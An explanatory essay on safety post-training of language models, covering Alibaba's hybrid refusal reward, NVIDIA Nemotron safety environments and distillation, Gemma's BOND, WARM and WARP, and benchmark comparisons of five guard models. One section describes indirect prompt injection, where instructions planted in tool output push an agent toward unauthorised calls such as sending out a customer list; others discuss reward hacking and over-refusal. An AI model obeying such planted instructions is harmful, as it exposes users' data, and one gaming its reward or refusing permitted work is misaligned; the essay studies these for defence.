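$$r_{\text{hybrid}}=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\;h) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\;h) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The guard model also decides whether an answer is a refusal. (The team doesn't specify whether "Controversial" counts as unsafe in this formula. If it doesn't, the hybrid reward is more lenient about borderline answers.)

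Suppose three answers to the bank request all have a helpfulness score of 3:

| Answer | Safety-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|
| The fake email | 0 | −10 |
| A refusal | 1 | −5 |
| A safe explanation of how such emails deceive people | 1 | 3 |

The safety-only reward scores the refusal and the explanation equally. But the guard model may flag a detail in an explanation of fraud and will almost never flag a refusal, so refusing earns a higher reward on average. The hybrid reward ranks the refusal between the other two responses. Like Meta's safety reward for Muse Glimmer and unlike Llama 2's switching rule, it also counts helpfulness on risky prompts.

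Scoring a refusal between the email and the explanation has a useful effect when rewards are compared with the group average. In a group of eight responses with four emails, two refusals and two explanations, the average hybrid reward is −5.5, and the advantages are −0.85 for each email, +0.09 for each refusal and +1.60 for each explanation. Refusing is slightly better than average, so training does not discourage it. Later, when the model no longer writes the email, a group might contain four refusals and four explanations. The average is then −1, and the advantages are −1 for each refusal and +1 for each explanation. Training therefore moves the model away from the email first and then away from plain refusals.

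For training prompts, the team used the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a public dataset that includes both direct requests and jailbreaks. Qwen3-4B answered each prompt eight times in thinking mode and eight times in non-thinking mode. The team dropped prompts whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe, because the model would have learned little from them, and kept 13,700 samples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode. The team trained with GSPO.

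The test used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak's evaluation set. The team had two other models judge safety, WildGuard (a guard model from outside Alibaba) and the much larger Qwen3-235B, so that a model would not score well for having learned Qwen3Guard's quirks. The safety figures below are the percentages of answers each judge rated safe. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, AIME25 tests mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

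| Mode | Model | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | Arena-Hard | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | Qwen3-4B | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Non-thinking | Safety-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Non-thinking | Hybrid reward | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking | Qwen3-4B | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
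| Thinking | Safety-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Thinking | Hybrid reward | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The safety-only model scored 100% on safety, as judged by WildGuard, by refusing nearly everything. The model trained with the hybrid reward scored within three points of that in both modes. Compared with the standard Qwen3-4B, its refusals fell by more than half in non-thinking mode and barely changed in thinking mode. This is a large improvement from about 20,000 training samples, and it shows that the standard model had much room to improve against jailbreaks, particularly in thinking mode.

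Qwen3-235B, the second judge, still rated 13.5% of the hybrid model's answers without thinking as unsafe, compared with 1.9% for WildGuard. That is seven times as many, whereas for the original model Qwen3-235B found only one and a half times as many unsafe answers as WildGuard. One possible reason is that the model learned to write answers that guard models in particular accept. Another is that engaging with a harmful request without fulfilling it often produces borderline text, which the two judges classify differently. They hardly disagree about the safety-only model because a flat refusal is easy to judge.

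The refusal rate is also hard to interpret because the Qwen Team doesn't state which prompts it covers. Rates such as 5.3% and 6.5% don't correspond to a whole number of the 210 harmless prompts, so the rate probably includes the harmful ones too, unless it is an average over several runs. If it covers all 2,210 prompts, the safety-only model must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones in non-thinking mode, which is too many. But the hybrid model's 5.3% would then mainly mean that it seldom refuses harmful requests outright, and would be weak evidence about over-refusal.

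That reading fits the training. Every training prompt was harmful, so the penalty of at least 5 points for refusing applied only to harmful requests. The model learned to answer them safely without refusing, for example by explaining how bank fraud works. That is probably the better reply to the bank email request. For a request for help with a nerve agent, a short refusal may be the best answer, and NVIDIA's response policy for its SFT data would allow one, but the hybrid reward pushes the model to say something helpful instead.

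The models lost some general ability. In thinking mode, GPQA fell from 55.9 to 51.2 with the hybrid reward and to 53.1 with the safety-only one. The team understates these drops when it writes that the safety-only run had no noticeable effect on the objective benchmarks and that the hybrid model retains high general capability. AIME25 fell by about two points with the hybrid reward, which is less than one question is worth on a 30-question exam, and Arena-Hard improved in both modes.

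The training and test prompts also came from the same dataset, so part of the gain may be specific to WildJailbreak's style of attack. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had stronger evidence on whether gains carry over to new attacks, because they kept the topics and jailbreaks in their DPO tests separate from those in training. Alibaba also ran the experiment on only one small model. The balance between refusing, answering safely and answering correctly might differ on a larger one, though nothing in the experiment suggests that the hybrid reward would fail there.

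### Nemotron 3 Super's two safety environments

NVIDIA included safety in the main reinforcement learning run for Nemotron 3 Super. After SFT, the model went through a stage with many kinds of task, then a stage on software engineering, and finally RLHF. The first stage used 21 environments and 37 datasets. An environment is a set of tasks with a way to score the model's attempts. Most of the environments cover subjects such as mathematics, code, science, puzzles and tool use, and two cover safety.

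NVIDIA uses one safety environment to reduce over-refusal on prompts that touch on safety and another to make the model robust to jailbreaks. A model could do well in the first by answering everything, or in the second by refusing everything, so it has to tell the two kinds of prompt apart to do well in both. Alibaba's hybrid reward balances safety against helpfulness within a single formula, whereas NVIDIA balances them by mixing two sets of prompts. NVIDIA's approach has the advantage of also training the model on requests it should answer, which Alibaba's training set left out.

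The jailbreak environment needed difficult prompts. NVIDIA started with prompts from its SFT data, but the model had already practised refusing those, so NVIDIA used an automated process to rework them against an early version of the model and kept those that often got a harmful answer. For the environments in general, it removed prompts that the model consistently got right after SFT and arranged the rest by difficulty. Both steps make it more likely that a group will contain good and bad answers.

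The algorithm was a form of GRPO. Each step generated 16 answers to each of 256 prompts and made one update from all 4,096 answers. To save time, NVIDIA let the model keep generating while its weights changed, so the beginning and end of an answer could come from slightly different versions of the model. NVIDIA kept these versions at most one step apart. It doesn't report how many of the 256 prompts concerned safety.

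NVIDIA calls this stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), although a refusal can't be verified the way a sum can. In describing the two safety environments, NVIDIA doesn't explain how they score an answer. Presumably a classifier or another language model assigns the scores, in which case they can be wrong in ways that a mathematics checker's scores can't.

NVIDIA found that training on all the environments at once gave stable gains, while training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. The same effect may partly explain the GPQA loss in Alibaba's experiment, where every prompt was a harmful request. A developer who adds safety in a separate run at the end has to check for such regressions, which are less likely when safety is part of a large mix.

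Nemotron 3 Super has a "low-effort" mode, in which it reasons briefly. According to NVIDIA, the low-effort examples in SFT covered mathematics, science questions and instruction following, and those in the multi-environment stage covered mathematics, science and competitive coding. Neither set included safety prompts. The model probably refuses in low-effort mode much as it does otherwise, but its refusals in that mode would be worth testing separately.

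### A reward model that follows written principles

The last stage that affects how Nemotron 3 Super answers is RLHF. It covered 18 billion tokens, slightly fewer than the software engineering stage. NVIDIA used it to improve instruction following, robustness and overall conversation quality.

The scores came from a generative reward model. The reward models for Llama 2 return a number directly, while a generative one writes out an assessment of the answers first, as a human marker might. NVIDIA built it from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 and trained it on three sources of human preferences: the HelpSteer3 dataset, the commercially usable part of a large collection of votes from the LMArena website, and some newer data. (The borrowing goes both ways, since Alibaba's helpfulness scorer was trained on HelpSteer2, which is NVIDIA's.)

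For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA trained this reward model to follow written principles. NVIDIA says these let it guide Nemotron's behaviour in important areas such as safety and identity (what the model says about itself). Its account of this stage doesn't quote any of the principles, but a hypothetical one for the bank request might read: "Prefer answers that contain no usable fraudulent text, and among those, prefer the one that does most to help the reader avoid fraud." The reward model would then rank the email last and the explanation first, even if the people who supplied the preference data had never compared such answers.

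This makes the policy much easier to change. With an ordinary reward model, the policy is implicit in thousands of choices by annotators, so a developer who wants shorter refusals has to collect new comparisons or relabel old ones. With a principle-following model, the developer can edit a sentence instead. But the result then depends on how the reward model interprets that sentence. Words like "usable" can be read in many ways, and the language model in training will learn to exploit any reading that gives poor answers high scores. The reward model was also built from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so it may retain some of Qwen's leanings about what is safe or sensitive.

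NVIDIA used the reward model throughout the multi-environment stage and in the final stage, a change from Nemotron 3 Nano. The model being trained therefore got feedback on the manner of its responses while it was learning mathematics and tool use.

Outsiders can examine more of NVIDIA's training process than of any comparable system's. NVIDIA has released the reward model and most of the environments. *Nemotron 3 Super Training Recipe* provides the commands for running the whole process, but only on the openly released data, and warns that the results will differ from those of the official model. The recipe's evaluation stage covers knowledge, reasoning, agents, chat, long documents and languages, but includes no safety tests. Measuring how much the two safety environments contribute would therefore require training the model with and without them and adding safety tests.

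## Distillation and model averaging

A model can also learn to refuse from another model that already does. In this method, called distillation, the developer still has to supply the prompts, but the second model, the teacher, supplies the answers or scores. Alibaba trained most of the Qwen3 family this way, and NVIDIA used distillation for the last major stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Google uses it for Gemma and also averages the weights of multiple models.

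### Copying answers and matching probabilities

In the simpler method, the teacher writes answers and the developer fine-tunes the student on them. This is ordinary SFT, and NVIDIA's safety examples already work this way because another model wrote the answers. The method's weakness is that the student sees only text the teacher would write. A teacher that refuses the bank request never produces the first line of the fake email, so the student isn't trained to stop once it has started one.

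In the second method, the student writes the answer. The teacher then processes that answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The usual measure of the distance is the reverse KL divergence:

$$D_t=\sum_{v}p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text the student has generated so far, $v$ runs over every possible next token, and $p_T$ is the teacher's probability. This is the KL penalty from RLHF with the teacher in place of the reference model.

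Suppose only two tokens can open the answer to the bank request: "Sorry", which starts a refusal, and "Dear", which starts the email.

| | "Sorry" | "Dear" | Reverse KL from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95% | 5% | 0 |
| Student before training | 40% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Student after training | 90% | 10% | 0.02 |

A developer can skip the sum and score only the token the student wrote, using $\log p_T-\log p_\theta$. Before training, "Dear" scores −2.48 and "Sorry" scores +0.86. The average, weighted by how often the student picks each token, is −1.14, which is the divergence with its sign reversed. Training on these scores is a kind of reinforcement learning in which each token gets its own score, whereas GRPO gives one score to the whole answer.

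Copying the teacher's answers minimises the divergence in the other direction, called the forward divergence, which is weighted by the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher in the example above gave "Dear" a probability of 0.1% instead of 5%, the untrained student's reverse divergence would triple to 3.47, while its forward divergence would rise only from 0.70 to 0.91. The reverse form heavily penalises a student for writing what the teacher would almost never write, so it suits refusals well.

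The result still depends on how the teacher behaves partway through a harmful answer. For example, the student may have begun a phishing email with "Dear customer, we have noticed". If the teacher would break off there, the student learns to break off too. But a teacher that has only learned to refuse at the start of an answer may give "unusual activity" the highest probability as the next words, and then the student gets better at finishing the email.

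### Gemma's combination of methods

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes post-training as a combination of distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher and reinforcement learning. Google cites earlier work on learning from the student's own answers, so it probably trained Gemma 3 this way at least partly, but it doesn't state this explicitly. Pre-training also used distillation. For each token, Google sampled 256 of the 262,000 vocabulary entries according to the teacher's probabilities, and trained the student to match the teacher on those entries.

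Gemma 3's reinforcement learning has several goals, including helpfulness, mathematics, coding and "minimizing model harmfulness". Google DeepMind lists three sources of reward: reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and known answers to mathematics problems. Only the reward models could score a refusal, so whatever Gemma 3 learned about harm in this phase almost certainly came from them. Google DeepMind bases this phase on improved versions of its own BOND, WARM and WARP methods.

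**BOND** starts from best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the best. Suppose the model refuses the bank request 40% of the time and the reward model always prefers the refusal. With eight answers, the chance of at least one refusal is $1-0.6^8$, or 98%, but every reply takes eight times as much computation to produce. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains the model so that a single answer is distributed like the best of N. Its loss combines the forward and reverse divergences, and the target moves with the model, which allows training in small steps. In the bank example, aiming for the best of two answers three times in a row would raise the refusal rate from 40% to 64%, then 87%, then 98%. Meta's rejection sampling for Llama also picked the best of several answers, but then simply fine-tuned on those answers.

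BOND relies completely on the reward model, and **WARM** is meant to make that model harder to exploit. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) identifies two causes of reward hacking: the language model's answers change during training, and the human preferences used to train the reward model are inconsistent. The method fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights. If one gives higher scores to refusals that cite statutes and another to long apologies, the average should keep less of either quirk while retaining their shared preference for refusing over writing the email. Because the average is a single model, scoring an answer takes no more compute than before.

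Averaging the weights works here because the models all start from the same pre-trained weights. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model, but researchers have found that when two models share a starting point, the points on the straight line between their weights usually perform well too.

**WARP** applies averaging to the language model itself. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, want more reward for a given distance from the starting model, and they average at three points:

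1. **During a run.** The KL penalty normally ties the model to a frozen copy from SFT. WARP ties it to a moving average of its own weights, $\theta_{\text{avg}}\leftarrow(1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{avg}}+\mu\,\theta$, with $\mu=0.01$. After 100 steps, the starting weights still make up 37% of that average, so the constraint loosens gradually.
2. **Between runs.** Several runs start from the same model, and WARP merges the changes each has made to the weights. It uses spherical interpolation, because a plain average shrinks changes that point in different directions. Two perpendicular changes of length 1 have a plain average of length 0.71, while the spherical version keeps the length at 1.
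3. **Back towards the start.** The final weights are $(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}}$. A value of $\eta$ near 1 keeps most of the reward, and a value near 0 keeps most of the original model.

The result becomes the starting point for another iteration. Training takes a lot of compute because every iteration needs several reinforcement learning runs, but the finished model is no slower to use. Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma and report better quality and alignment.

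WARP could either help or harm safety. Ramé and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of a model's answers until it ends up "systematically refusing to answer", and staying closer to the original model should help prevent that. But the third step presumably also weakens some of the refusals that reinforcement learning has taught. The size of this effect depends on $\eta$, and Google doesn't give its value in the description of Gemma 3's post-training.

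That description omits most of the details needed to judge the safety training, including which model was the teacher, how the teacher learned to refuse, the number of reward models, the weight on harmfulness and the share of prompts that concern safety. Readers therefore can't tell whether Gemma's refusals come mostly from the teacher or from the rewards. Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemma 3*, mentions "alignment with our safety policies via fine-tuning", which could describe either.

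The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* leaves the same gaps. It describes a similar approach with an added thinking mode, and its passage on safety policies mentions "train-time mitigations" without describing any. Its account of instruction tuning also doesn't specify whether rewards cover the reasoning trace, as in Alibaba's experiment with Qwen3-4B, or only the answer.

### From large to small Qwen3 models

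The six smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, learned from two larger ones, with 32 and 235 billion, by both methods above. They were first trained on answers that the larger models generated in thinking and non-thinking mode. Then each smaller model generated its own answers in one mode or the other, and training matched its token probabilities to a larger model's.

The Qwen Team compared the second step with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model that had already copied answers:

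| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied answers only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then matching probabilities | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation outperformed reinforcement learning in every comparison and used a tenth of the compute. It also helped the model solve problems it had not solved before. Given 64 attempts at each AIME'25 problem, the starting model solved 83.3% of the problems at least once. Reinforcement learning left that figure unchanged, while distillation raised it to 86.7%.

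The comparison used only mathematics and code, so it doesn't show whether refusals transfer just as well. The teacher can pass on refusals only if some prompts call for them, and the Qwen Team's description of the two steps gives the modes of the answers but not their topics. If harmful requests were rare among the prompts, the students had little chance to learn from a teacher's refusals.

Other results on Qwen3 are only suggestive. Qwen3-4B, one of the distilled models, resisted jailbreaks poorly before Alibaba gave it extra safety training. Refusals may have transferred poorly, or the teachers may have had the same weakness, but Alibaba's experiment didn't test the teachers on the same prompts. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues also got mixed results when they trained Qwen3 base models to copy Claude's safety reasoning.

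The student's size may be a bigger obstacle than the method. Like the smaller Llama 3, a small student may be worse at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. It could then learn to refuse as often as its teacher but refuse the wrong requests, such as the question about recognising a fake bank email.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra's specialist teachers

Google and Alibaba use distillation to pass on a larger model's abilities, while NVIDIA used it on Nemotron 3 Ultra to combine specialists of the same size. After SFT, Ultra went through reinforcement learning in many different environments, including some for safety. Each batch had few examples from any one environment, and NVIDIA found it increasingly hard to balance them. So it trained more than ten separate teachers, each with its own data and methods, for subjects such as software engineering, search, office work, science and chat.

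For each of the 1,024 prompts in a batch, Ultra writes one answer, and the teacher for that subject scores every token as $\log p_T-\log p_\theta$, the teacher's log-probability minus Ultra's. Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't need several answers per prompt to calculate an average, and NVIDIA saw no benefit from adding more. NVIDIA also tried matching the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, instead of scoring just the one Ultra wrote, but got worse results on some agent tasks, probably because the teacher's probabilities become unreliable when Ultra has written something the teacher never would.

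The main method had the same problem, because many of the teachers had gone through different SFT from Ultra. They reasoned in a different style and gave poor guidance on Ultra's answers. NVIDIA fixed this with a warm-up, a light round of SFT on the teachers' data. On GDPval, a test of office work, Ultra started at 28.9 and reached 46.7 with the warm-up but only 35.3 without it. On HLE, a set of very hard academic questions, the warm-up made little difference.

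There were two rounds. After the first, NVIDIA trained new teachers for coding, chat, tool use, software engineering and office work from the improved Ultra. It reused several of the others, then distilled them all into Ultra again. The table shows how much of the gap to each teacher the two rounds closed:

| Test | Before | After two rounds | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use in conversation (TauBench Telecom) | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90% |
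| Avoiding made-up answers (OmniScience) | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| Following exact instructions (IFBench) | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
| Olympiad mathematics (IMOAnswerBench) | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Hard academic questions (HLE) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

NVIDIA attributes the pattern to what the student can already write. Distillation works well when the teacher mainly prefers some of the student's existing answers over others, such as declining to answer a question when unsure. It works less well when the teacher has learned a line of reasoning that the student almost never produces, because the student rarely writes the text that the teacher would score highly.

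By that logic, refusals should transfer better than difficult reasoning. Any model that has been through SFT can already write a refusal, so it only has to learn when to do so. The OmniScience result is encouraging because declining to guess is similar to refusing, although it requires the model to judge what it knows rather than what a request could lead to. None of the 11 benchmarks NVIDIA uses to measure this stage's effect tests refusals of harmful requests.

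It is also unclear which teacher, if any, was responsible for those refusals. For subjects without a specialist, NVIDIA used a copy of Ultra from before distillation as the teacher. If those subjects included ordinary harmful requests, this stage taught Ultra nothing new about them. The frozen copy would have worked like the KL penalty in RLHF, correcting Ultra whenever training on other subjects changed how it refused.

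NVIDIA's public guide for reproducing the training suggests a larger role for one specialist. The guide uses a smaller panel of five teachers, one of which NVIDIA describes as specialising in "instruction following, abstention, and refusal behavior". In the technical report, the corresponding teacher covers instructions and factual accuracy, so "refusal" could just mean declining to guess. However, the guide's command for training that teacher also loads a content-safety judge, Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, which suggests that the training data includes harmful requests. The commands for Ultra's main reinforcement learning stage include the same judge, so Ultra's safety rewards there probably come from a guard model with 4 billion parameters, less than 1% of Ultra's size.

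That difference in size is a concern because NVIDIA reports that larger models increasingly exploit weaknesses in their reward models, particularly in smaller reward models. For the chat teacher, NVIDIA therefore built a new generative reward model from Ultra itself. Google addresses the same problem by averaging several reward models. NVIDIA's approach takes more compute to run but may catch subtler faults.

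### Learning to ignore planted instructions

One of Ultra's teachers deals only with safety. It trains the model to resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads during a task. These attacks are more dangerous for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent can send files and change records.

NVIDIA built a set of realistic tasks from several kinds of business. In each one, the user makes a harmless request that requires the agent to read something with a tool, such as a support ticket, a résumé or a patient's chart notes. The text the tool returns contains a planted instruction to use a second, sensitive tool, which the user's task doesn't require. The planted instructions cover four kinds of harm: unauthorised actions, changes to data, denial of service and data theft.

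The customer complaint with a planted request to send out the company's customer list would fit this pattern. NVIDIA's SFT data for Nemotron 3 Super already covered such prompts, but here the model has a working tool it could use to send the list.

To make the attacks difficult, NVIDIA had Nemotron 3 Super rewrite each planted instruction until the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano followed it, and kept only the attacks that succeeded. Nano has 30 billion parameters and Ultra has 550 billion, so some of these attacks may have been easy for Ultra to resist.

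A program scores each attack by checking the agent's tool calls. It counts the attack as resisted unless the agent called the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen arguments. This check is as definite as running software tests, so this is a rare case where RLVR suits safety well.

The check is also narrow because it detects only the forbidden call. An agent would pass if it sent the customer list to a slightly different address, pasted the list into its reply, or did nothing at all. NVIDIA says the teacher also provides supervision for completing the user's task, but the check it describes doesn't measure this. Without a separate reward for completing the task, the teacher could become too cautious, like a chatbot trained only on refusals.

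How well Ultra learned this from its teacher may depend on the length of the task. For most agent tasks in the distillation stage, NVIDIA had Ultra write only one turn, because running whole tasks alongside short questions was too slow. If that applied here, Ultra practised the next step after reading a planted instruction, but got less practice with instructions that take effect several steps later.

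## Guard models, system prompts and what is left to the deployer

All the training described so far changes the model's weights. A deployer, meaning anyone who runs the model as part of a product, can add protection without changing the weights. They can write a **system prompt**, which is text the model reads before the user's first message, and use a guard model to check the model's inputs and outputs. These measures are usually called guardrails. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) defines guardrails as programmable rules that sit between users and the model. For example, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails lets a deployer keep conversations on a topic, block harmful or false content, and stop the model from running malicious code.

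Safety training has to produce one set of behaviours for everyone who downloads the model. Only the deployer knows whether the model is serving a bank's fraud team or a homework app, and the deployer can change a rule in an afternoon without retraining anything. But a guard model needs its own memory and delays every message, whereas trained refusals are already in the weights.

### One request through three checks

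*Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a working arrangement of this kind in an assistant that answers questions about university policy. Before the system looks anything up, one component screens each question and answers prohibited ones with a fixed refusal. Instructions in the prompt constrain the model while it writes. Another component then reads the draft, corrects minor violations and rejects the draft if any are serious.

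Suppose a company builds a general chatbot the same way, with a guard model checking both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and a user asks for the fake bank email.

1. **Input check.** The guard model reads the request and labels it unsafe. The application sends a fixed refusal, and the main model never sees the request.
2. **The model.** The user tries again, now asking for a realistic message from a bank's security team for a novel. This time the guard model lets the request through. The main model receives the system prompt followed by the request. It may refuse because of its safety training, or it may write the email.
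3. **Output check.** The guard model reads the request together with the draft. A finished email that asks for a password is easier to recognise as fraud than a vague request about a novel, so the guard model may well catch it here, and the application discards the draft.

Three layers that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if their misses were unrelated. In practice they would miss more, because a disguised request that gets past the guard model has a fair chance of getting past the main model too. False alarms also add up. If each of the two guard checks wrongly blocks 2% of harmless conversations, the product may block nearly 4% of them, in addition to those the main model wrongly refuses.

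The question about how to recognise a fake bank email is likely to be wrongly rejected. *Carolina Guide* reports this problem with valid questions that happened to contain a trigger word. When its system rejects a question as out of scope, it now searches for related material that it is allowed to discuss and offers the user a rephrased question to click on.

Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, but most guard models need the complete text, so the deployer can either make the user wait or risk showing part of a harmful answer. The Qwen Team offers a streaming version of Qwen3Guard with an extra layer that classifies each token as it appears, so that the application can cut the answer off. The team reports that this version is slightly less accurate than the one that reads whole answers.

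### Five guard models

Each of the five developers has published at least one guard model:

| Guard model | Parameters | Reads | Returns | Accepts a custom policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | Text and images | Label | No |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2, 9 or 27 billion | Text | Score | Yes |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Text | One of three labels, with a category | No, only strict or loose mode |
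| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (NVIDIA) | 4 billion | Text and one image | Label, with optional categories and reasoning | Yes |
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | 3 billion | Text and images | Score | Yes |

(Google has a separate 4-billion-parameter model for images, ShieldGemma 2.)

A guard model with a fixed policy has its categories trained into its weights, so a deployer who disagrees with them has to retrain it. NVIDIA's model instead accepts a written policy along with the conversation. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model can also write a short piece of reasoning for an auditor to read. The reasoning doesn't reliably improve the verdict. In a test with custom policies for different settings, reasoning raised the F1 score from 0.72 to 0.83 in a game scenario but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 in a film scenario.

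Shieldstral reduces everything to a yes-or-no question. The deployer supplies an instruction that sets the strictness, a question such as "Does this message pose as a company to obtain a password?", and the text or image to judge. The model then computes one score from its raw outputs for the words "yes" and "no":

$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the output for "yes" is two points higher than the one for "no", the score is 0.88. Mistral counts any score above 0.5 as a violation, but a deployer can choose another threshold.

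To prepare the model for questions nobody had anticipated, Mistral trained it on about 54 million examples, many of which pair one text with two questions. The technical report *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli et al., 2026) describes using a language model to rewrite harmless text so that it breaks one rule but not a closely related one. A fake bank email might come with a question about phishing, answered "yes", and one about malware, answered "no". A model that has only learned to detect harmful text in general will get the second question wrong.

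Mistral tested this on a separate set of 52 narrow categories. Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3, against 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which is nearly seven times as large and reasons before it answers. NVIDIA's model did better than Shieldstral on physical harm (94.2 against 90.0) and sexual abuse (93.5 against 85.7). On physical harm, Qwen3Guard scored only 62.6 and Llama Guard 4 55.1. These low scores are weak evidence of their quality, because many of the texts that count as negative in this test are harmful in some other way, and a guard with its own fixed categories can't adjust to the one being tested.

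### How accurate they are

*Shieldstral* is also the most useful source for ordinary accuracy, because Mistral ran all five guard models on the same data. The table shows F1 scores on two multilingual benchmarks combined, PolyGuard and RTP-LX. The last column averages languages outside the ten most prominent ones:

| Guard model | English prompts | English answers | Arabic prompts | Indonesian prompts | Prompts in other languages |
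|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.9 | 65.8 | 51.5 | 42.8 | 48.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 52.0 | 58.3 | 32.3 | 44.7 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.6 | 87.7 | 74.6 | 65.1 | 68.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 88.7 | 87.4 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 83.7 |
| Shieldstral | 91.4 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 55.5 | 68.7 |

Mistral's Shieldstral ranks first in English on Mistral's own test. NVIDIA's model is the better choice for checking prompts in many other languages, and Mistral acknowledges that Shieldstral is weak in Arabic, Indonesian and languages with little training data.

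Every developer's tables favour its own model, usually through scoring choices that look reasonable. Mistral scored Qwen3Guard by averaging its results in strict and loose mode, while the Qwen Team used whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. The Qwen Team's method gives its 8-billion-parameter model an average of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, the best in its table. But a deployer has to pick one mode without knowing which benchmark its users' prompts resemble. The average would be 86.2 with strict mode throughout and 86.3 with loose mode, both slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen, an older and smaller competitor.

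NVIDIA is more candid about text, where its summary table shows its model trailing Qwen3Guard on three established benchmarks, by 0.85 to 0.89 for prompts and 0.83 to 0.86 for answers. NVIDIA and Mistral both claim the lead on images. NVIDIA reports an average of 0.81 against 0.68 for the next-best model, and Mistral reports 83.8 against 77.6. Both claims can be true, because two of Mistral's three image benchmarks contain images without any conversation, and NVIDIA designed its model to judge conversations.

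The two companies also report conflicting results for text. Singh and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard scores higher than NVIDIA's model for prompts on both PolyGuard and RTP-LX, while Mistral reports that NVIDIA's model scores higher on the two benchmarks combined. Mistral averages the two modes, which probably explains some of the difference. I would not read anything into a three-point gap between two guard models unless the same model leads in several tests.

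The gap between Llama Guard 4 and the newer models is much larger, and researchers outside these companies found it too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, compared existing guard models with one of their own:

| Guard model | F1, prompts | F1, answers | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 68.8 | 65.1 | 29 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 65.5 | 64.4 | 62 ms |
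| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion, loose) | 80.7 | 78.0 | 33 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion, strict) | 76.5 | 81.3 | 64 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion, loose) | 83.7 | 79.1 | 64 ms |

Llama Guard 4 takes twice as long as its predecessor and is no more accurate on text, though it can also read images. A Qwen3Guard model one-twentieth of its size does better. (Liu and colleagues' own guard model has the highest average in their table, by 0.4 points.)

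These averages don't show what each guard model is good at. In the Qwen Team's tests, Llama Guard 4 scored 98.0 and 97.2 on two sets of plainly dangerous prompts, but 51.3 on ToxicChat. It seems to recognise requests for weapons but miss much abusive language, which its list of hazards hardly covers. ShieldGemma 9B showed nearly the reverse pattern, scoring 82.1 on OpenAI's moderation set but 60.6 on HarmBench, one of the two sets of plainly dangerous prompts. A company worried about fraud and a company that runs a forum for teenagers should not choose a guard model by the same average.

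False alarms also depend on the product. NVIDIA's model wrongly flags about 3% of harmless images and documents across three benchmarks. Most of these errors involve scanned forms and similar documents, which can look like private information, so they would be a bigger problem in an insurance office than in a drawing app. Singh and colleagues tell deployers to audit the model against their own policies, users and settings.

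### Mistral's approach

Meta, Google, Alibaba and NVIDIA present guard models and system prompts as additions to safety training. Mistral has relied on them more heavily from the start.

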